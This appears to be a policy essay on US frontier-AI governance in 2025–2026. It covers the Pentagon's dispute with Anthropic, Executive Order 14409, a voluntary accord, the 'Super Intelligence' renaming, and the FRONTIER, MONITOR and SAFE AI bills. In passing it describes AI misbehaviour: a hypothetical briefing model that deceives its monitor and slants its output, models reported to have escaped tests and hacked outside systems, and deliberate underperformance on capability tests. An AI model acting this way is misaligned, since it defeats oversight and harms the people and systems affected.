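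In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions as a condition of putting Claude on a new department-wide platform. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on February 26.

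Trump responded the next afternoon by calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordering every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

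The government's main argument was that military control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote (reported by MeriTalk). Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not a company that forbids a lawful operation. AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in the D.C. case that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

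Officials also cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. More recently, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said this raised doubts about whether the company would stop its software from working. He also said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions.

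Amodei defended the restrictions partly on engineering grounds, saying Anthropic did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully might permit far more than legislators had expected. It appealed to conscience and to its founding purpose as well. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

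The incidents are weak evidence of a threat. The disease agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The request for real-time permission is a better reason for concern, since a commander may not have time to contact the company. But it is a stronger reason to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic a security threat.

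### Two courts, two definitions

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
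|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 procurement provision, now 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| What counts | Covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract | Control over how the product works, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for criticizing them | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
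| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

The courts read much of the same history differently. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a danger, and that Michael had complained in his four-page justification about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but did not think it had caused the exclusion.

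A central question became how much control Anthropic has over Claude once the military is using it. In his memo, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with "hidden biases or backdoors". In court, Anthropic showed that it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model on the military's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train new versions to follow its own moral judgments. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its contractors test each version and decide when to deploy it.

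The D.C. Circuit accepted the argument about new versions. The majority wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a replacement (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

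This brings alignment into the law without using the word. Lin's order describes "alignment" techniques as training that makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. The D.C. Circuit's majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, every developer manipulates its model during alignment training. The law allows exclusion only if there is also a risk that the manipulation will deny or disrupt the system's use, but a company that openly refuses certain uses supplies evidence of that risk.

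Judge Karen Henderson objected to this consequence in her dissent. She read the law as aimed at deceptive, deliberately subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority replied that the definition depends on what a company does, not why. That reading is reasonable for "manipulate" alone, but the word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which favors Henderson's reading.

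The government's technical argument also applies to other companies' models. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. If so, it can't fully check any company's model for hidden values. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in itself than other such models, and relied on a lack of trust in its maker. An agency may sensibly prefer a supplier it trusts, but it can't tell from a supplier's contractual promise of "any lawful use" what that supplier has trained its model to do.

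FIRE (2026) and other civil-liberties groups argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as design choices. That argument could also help a company with conservative values resist a future administration. It would not require any agency to buy Claude, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take it. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems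 and its contractors' defense work. Lin rejected the wider bans, so contractors can use Claude in work for other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it.

The dispute also seems to have shaped federal policy. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai cites the Council on Foreign Relations as directly linking the June memorandum's vendor clause to the dispute. The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

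### Controllable by whom, and neutral about what?

Each substitute for alignment gives a different person the final say over what a model does.

| Duty | Who decides what the model should do | Example | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model under the developer's control | The developer | SB 1047's shutdown rule, which Newsom vetoed | That it can detect dangerous behavior and stop it |
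| Make the model available for any lawful use | The government customer | Hegseth's contract term | That its terms forbid no lawful use |
| Keep the model's output neutral | Nobody in particular; the standard is accuracy and balance | The Unbiased AI Principles | Test results and disclosures |

The first two duties conflict most directly over the off switch, which SB 1047 would have required developers to keep and the June memorandum bars vendors from having. Because SB 1047 covered only copies that the developer controlled, a company could have obeyed both by giving the government a copy of its model and keeping no control over it, as Anthropic did with Claude. But then only the government can stop that copy if something goes wrong.

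Suppose the Navy uses a model to brief commanders every morning during a blockade, including on the political reaction at home. The developer tests its own copy and finds that the model sometimes skips documents and hides this from the software that monitors it, and that it plays down criticism from one political party. A corrected version needs three more days of testing.

If the developer's control came first, the developer would stop the model immediately, because a system that deceives its monitors could be hiding something worse. The commanders would then lose their briefings for three days. The Navy might reasonably prefer to keep a flawed model running, and under the June memorandum that is its decision. Under a neutrality rule, someone could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to cover both parties equally, which might fix the slant by the next morning but would not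 address the deception. Even that change could need the Navy's approval if it counts as a material modification.

The June memorandum also forbids national security agencies to use AI to "embed ideological bias", but this may not cover unintended bias. A contract could handle the case better by requiring the developer to report both faults immediately and a named officer to decide within hours whether the model keeps running. The memorandum bars a developer from changing the model without telling the Navy, but it requires neither of these steps, so a developer could find a fault and not report it.

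## 2026: frontier model review returns as security policy

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, under which the federal government could require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Testing continued by agreement, and in May 2026 CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, signed new agreements with developers. On June 2, Trump added a second way for the government to review models with Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show it their most capable models before release. He presented the order as cybersecurity policy.

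The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not contain the words "safe" or "safety." It promises to deploy "the best and most secure technology" against threats. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses "the best and safest tech" in nearly the same sentence, so the administration was apparently still willing to use the older word.

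But the order did more than relabel safety testing as cybersecurity. Much of it dealt with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models had become good at finding. The Treasury Secretary had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). With voluntary help from AI companies, the clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm reported ones, and decide which patches to distribute first. CISA, which Senator Cruz's committee had accused of censorship, had to make defensive tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

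### Ninety days become thirty

Trump pulled an earlier version of the order on May 21. That draft provided for 90 days of early access to new models, and the version he signed twelve days later provides for up to 30. Under the signed order, early access is supposed to work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
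3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses.

Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer a single day and still meet the terms. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not specify how long they should have it before the public release.

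For a developer, 90 days is a long time to hold back a finished product while rivals release theirs. A 30-day limit gives testers a third of that time, which is probably enough to measure a model's hacking ability, because software can run and score most of the tasks. It would be harder to find out in 30 days whether a model hides some of its abilities, or to test it again after the developer has changed it.

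Trump also ruled out a licensing system. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* nonetheless notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Order 14110.

### A threshold that only the government can see

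Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the order does not define the term by size, cost or any other public measure, a company cannot tell from its own records whether its model is covered and has to ask.

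There are decent reasons to keep the test secret. Publishing it would show attackers which skills worry the government most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sensible, and companies from checking whether officials have treated their competitors the same way. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

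The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August. Critics objected that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. The order's text partly supports them, because three agencies build the benchmark but the NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting other officials. The NSA is an obvious choice to judge hacking ability, but its work also includes breaking into foreign networks. It therefore has its own uses for a model that hacks well, and may not be a neutral judge of when others should have it.

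The order sets no penalty for staying out of the arrangement. By December, however, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill requiring approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this is right, developers already wait for an approval that no law requires. A company that sells to the government would have good reason to wait, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. It would also have no way to challenge a refusal, because the order creates no right to sue and there is no formal decision to appeal.

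| | Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Order 14409 (since June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under the provisional test | Above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| Who can tell | Anyone who knows how much computing power the developer used | The government, and developers that ask it |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
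| Main subjects | Biological weapons, software flaws, influence on events, self-replication | Cyber capabilities |
| Company's duty | Mandatory reports | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The security approach is stronger in one respect, because testers learn more from using a model than from reading its developer's report. But a developer with something to hide can decline to have its model tested.

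The two orders would also cover different models. One model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, might give expert advice on dangerous pathogens but be poor at hacking, while another, trained with only 4 × 10²⁵, might be able to break into most corporate networks. Biden's computing threshold, which California's SB 53 also uses, covers only the first model, while Trump's classified benchmark would probably cover only the second. Governor Newsom had complained in 2024 that rules based on size overlook small, dangerous models, and the benchmark solves that problem only for cyberattacks.

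CAISI could still test the model with expert knowledge of pathogens if the developer had an agreement with CAISI, because its work covers biological and chemical risks. But Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and an intelligence agency decides which models the order covers.

Trump's order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires prosecutors to prove that someone acted knowingly or intentionally. That fits a criminal who directs a model to attack a bank, but not a developer whose model leaves a test environment and enters another company's systems unprompted. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of roughly the second kind.

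### Six companies promise four layers of control

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

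The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
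- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

The voluntary pact covers more than Order 14409, which concerns only cyber capabilities. It also restores outside audits, which California's legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier. It uses the word "alignment", which the drafters of binding texts had mostly avoided. A voluntary pact can use the word without specifying whose intentions a model must follow.

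Under the accord's fourth layer, people raising safety concerns could go to the directors, although the directors might ignore them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report from that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better monitoring would not have helped if the executives were free to ignore the results.

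No part of the accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text commits the companies to the four layers whether or not any law requires them, as Sacks would wish, but also says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, which is consistent with Amodei's remark.

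Events over the next two months fit Amodei's reading somewhat better. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the new terminology. Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The accord as Mascellino describes it had no such deadline.

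The FTC's involvement could matter because the agency can act against companies that deceive their customers. A developer that advertises its compliance with the accord but never hires an auditor might be breaking the law, even though the accord is voluntary. The FTC might not bring such a case, however, against a company the president had just praised.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards for AI safety. In 2024, Cruz had accused rich AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products and then helping to write the rules. Two years later, a Republican president invited six of them to set the standards. Voluntary standards do not bind competitors the way a statute would, as supporters can point out. But a small company will face rules written by its largest rivals if the Super Intelligence Force or a customer starts to expect everyone to follow the standards.

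### The government stops saying "artificial intelligence"

The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and says that it "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and a White House fact sheet said that the old name implied the technology merely copied human thought, as Stanciuc reported. Before signing, he polled his followers on Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

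The new name was already in use for something else. Researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence", usually written as one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the U.S. Code already calls artificial intelligence, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), so the term officially covers even the government's spam filters.

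The order changed almost nothing else in law. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless Congress or an agency amends them. The order applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It sets no deadline for agencies to switch and places no duty on AI developers. Trump's order on the Department of War also left statutory names unchanged.

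Agencies switched gradually. On October 2, AI.gov, the administration's AI strategy site, used "AI" 45 times but never used "Super Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits. By October 29, the site was titled SI.gov and the page no longer used "AI". In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that a State Department page about supply chains used both terms. When the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. The White House's fact sheet calls the legislative framework of March 2026 the "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework", although "Super Intelligence" did not become the official term until September.

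In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warned that companies will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. A vendor could receive a federal questionnaire about its "SI" while its contracts, its insurance and the state laws it must follow all refer to "AI". In California, Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Wiley added that the order could have further effects if federal terms diverge from those in international industry standards.

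The order's one firm deadline could have larger consequences. It gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, until November 28 to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and any changes to the existing definition of AI. As of December 6 there was no public sign that he had done so, and Giella still described the borrowed definition as current. Kratsios may have submitted the proposal privately by the deadline, since it goes to the president.

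If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change what the law covers as well as what officials call the technology. A definition limited to the most capable systems would fit the name better, but statutes that relied on it would stop covering simpler programs unless Congress made an exception. Wiley thought changes might reach the laws that underlie NIST's work on AI standards and contain Congress's references to safety, fairness and bias. Renaming the technology throughout the U.S. Code while keeping the old definition would be clumsy but leave the legal duties unchanged.

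### When "Super Intelligence" meets a ban on superintelligence

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that their bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill came amid calls from industry and government for a pause in the most advanced AI development.

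Trump and Sanders now use nearly the same word for very different things:

| System | AI in the U.S. Code | "Super Intelligence" in Trump's order | Superintelligence as researchers use the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| System that surpasses the best people in virtually every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Congress passed a ban with its own definition of superintelligence, Trump's order would not widen it, because the statute's definition would control and the order applies only to documents that are not statutes. An agency could go on buying spam filters as "SI", and that label would not make the seller guilty of violating the ban. The new department's website would have to promote "Super Intelligence" while also explaining the penalties for superintelligence under the ban.

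A ban that left the word undefined would be much riskier. Courts normally give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, and a developer facing charges could point out that the federal government had been calling every kind of AI "Super Intelligence" for months. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, so the developer could argue that nobody knew which systems were banned. A court would probably find that Congress had not banned spam filters, but it might find it harder to decide whether the ban covered a frontier model.

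The worst combination would be a careless merger of the two proposals. Suppose Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the U.S. Code, as Trump wants, but kept the old definition. If a separate act then banned "super intelligence" using that definition, the ban, read literally, would cover nearly all AI. Drafters could avoid this by adding a sentence that states what the banned systems can do.

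Trump wrote in November that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", by which he meant the whole industry. Even without such an accident, a proposal to ban superintelligence can now sound like a proposal to ban all AI, including computers that sort mail. But his term also helps supporters of a ban, because voters who hear that the government is promoting super intelligence may think of the dangerous kind. Trump said on December 4 that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

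Congress seems unlikely to adopt the president's wording soon. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence. That would restore something like the researchers' meaning while keeping the president's abbreviation.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three other federal bills would regulate frontier models without banning them, and none has "Super Intelligence" in its name. By early December, two were before Congress and the third was a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, who welcomed the bills, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would also leave stronger state laws in place.

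The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its full name, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, avoids the word "safety". According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including substantial later modifications. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that developers' duties depended on their size and included model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

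Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go well beyond monitoring by barring companies from releasing advanced models without approval. Schiff, a California Democrat, had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake.

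The word "safe" returned to the title of a federal proposal with the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. The headline of their November outline, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), put "safety" next to "bipartisan" rather than replacing it with "security" or "transparency".

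| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revised bill | Introduced bill | Discussion draft |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations, in the July version | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval needed for release | Binding standards |
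| Release | Government can block dangerous models | Forbidden without approval | Government can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Use inside the company | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | Tests before internal deployment |

FRONTIER and MONITOR would at least partly address the complaint about Order 14409 by separating the organizations that test models from the government that sets the rules. But if developers choose and pay their own testers, a tester that fails too many models may lose customers. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by using government evaluators, but then the government would again both write the standard and apply it. It would also have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

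SAFE AI would give officials the broadest control. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into developing a model, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and hours. A limit on capability growth would need an agreed way to measure capabilities, and a company could pass by having its model deliberately do badly on the chosen test. CAISI, which would hold these powers, had "safety" removed from its name in 2025 and became the industry's "primary point of contact" with the government.

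The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If a model broke out of a test and damaged a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the developer without relying on a criminal law that requires intent. In many cases, SB 53 would not require the developer to report such a break-in. Liability would give developers a strong reason to secure their tests, but they might also run fewer of them or disclose less about what went wrong.

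Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. A company could release several generations of models in those 18 months, but a shorter delay would leave the new regulator little time to hire evaluators and write standards. It might then have to approve or block models before it knew how to judge them.

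The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses but will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
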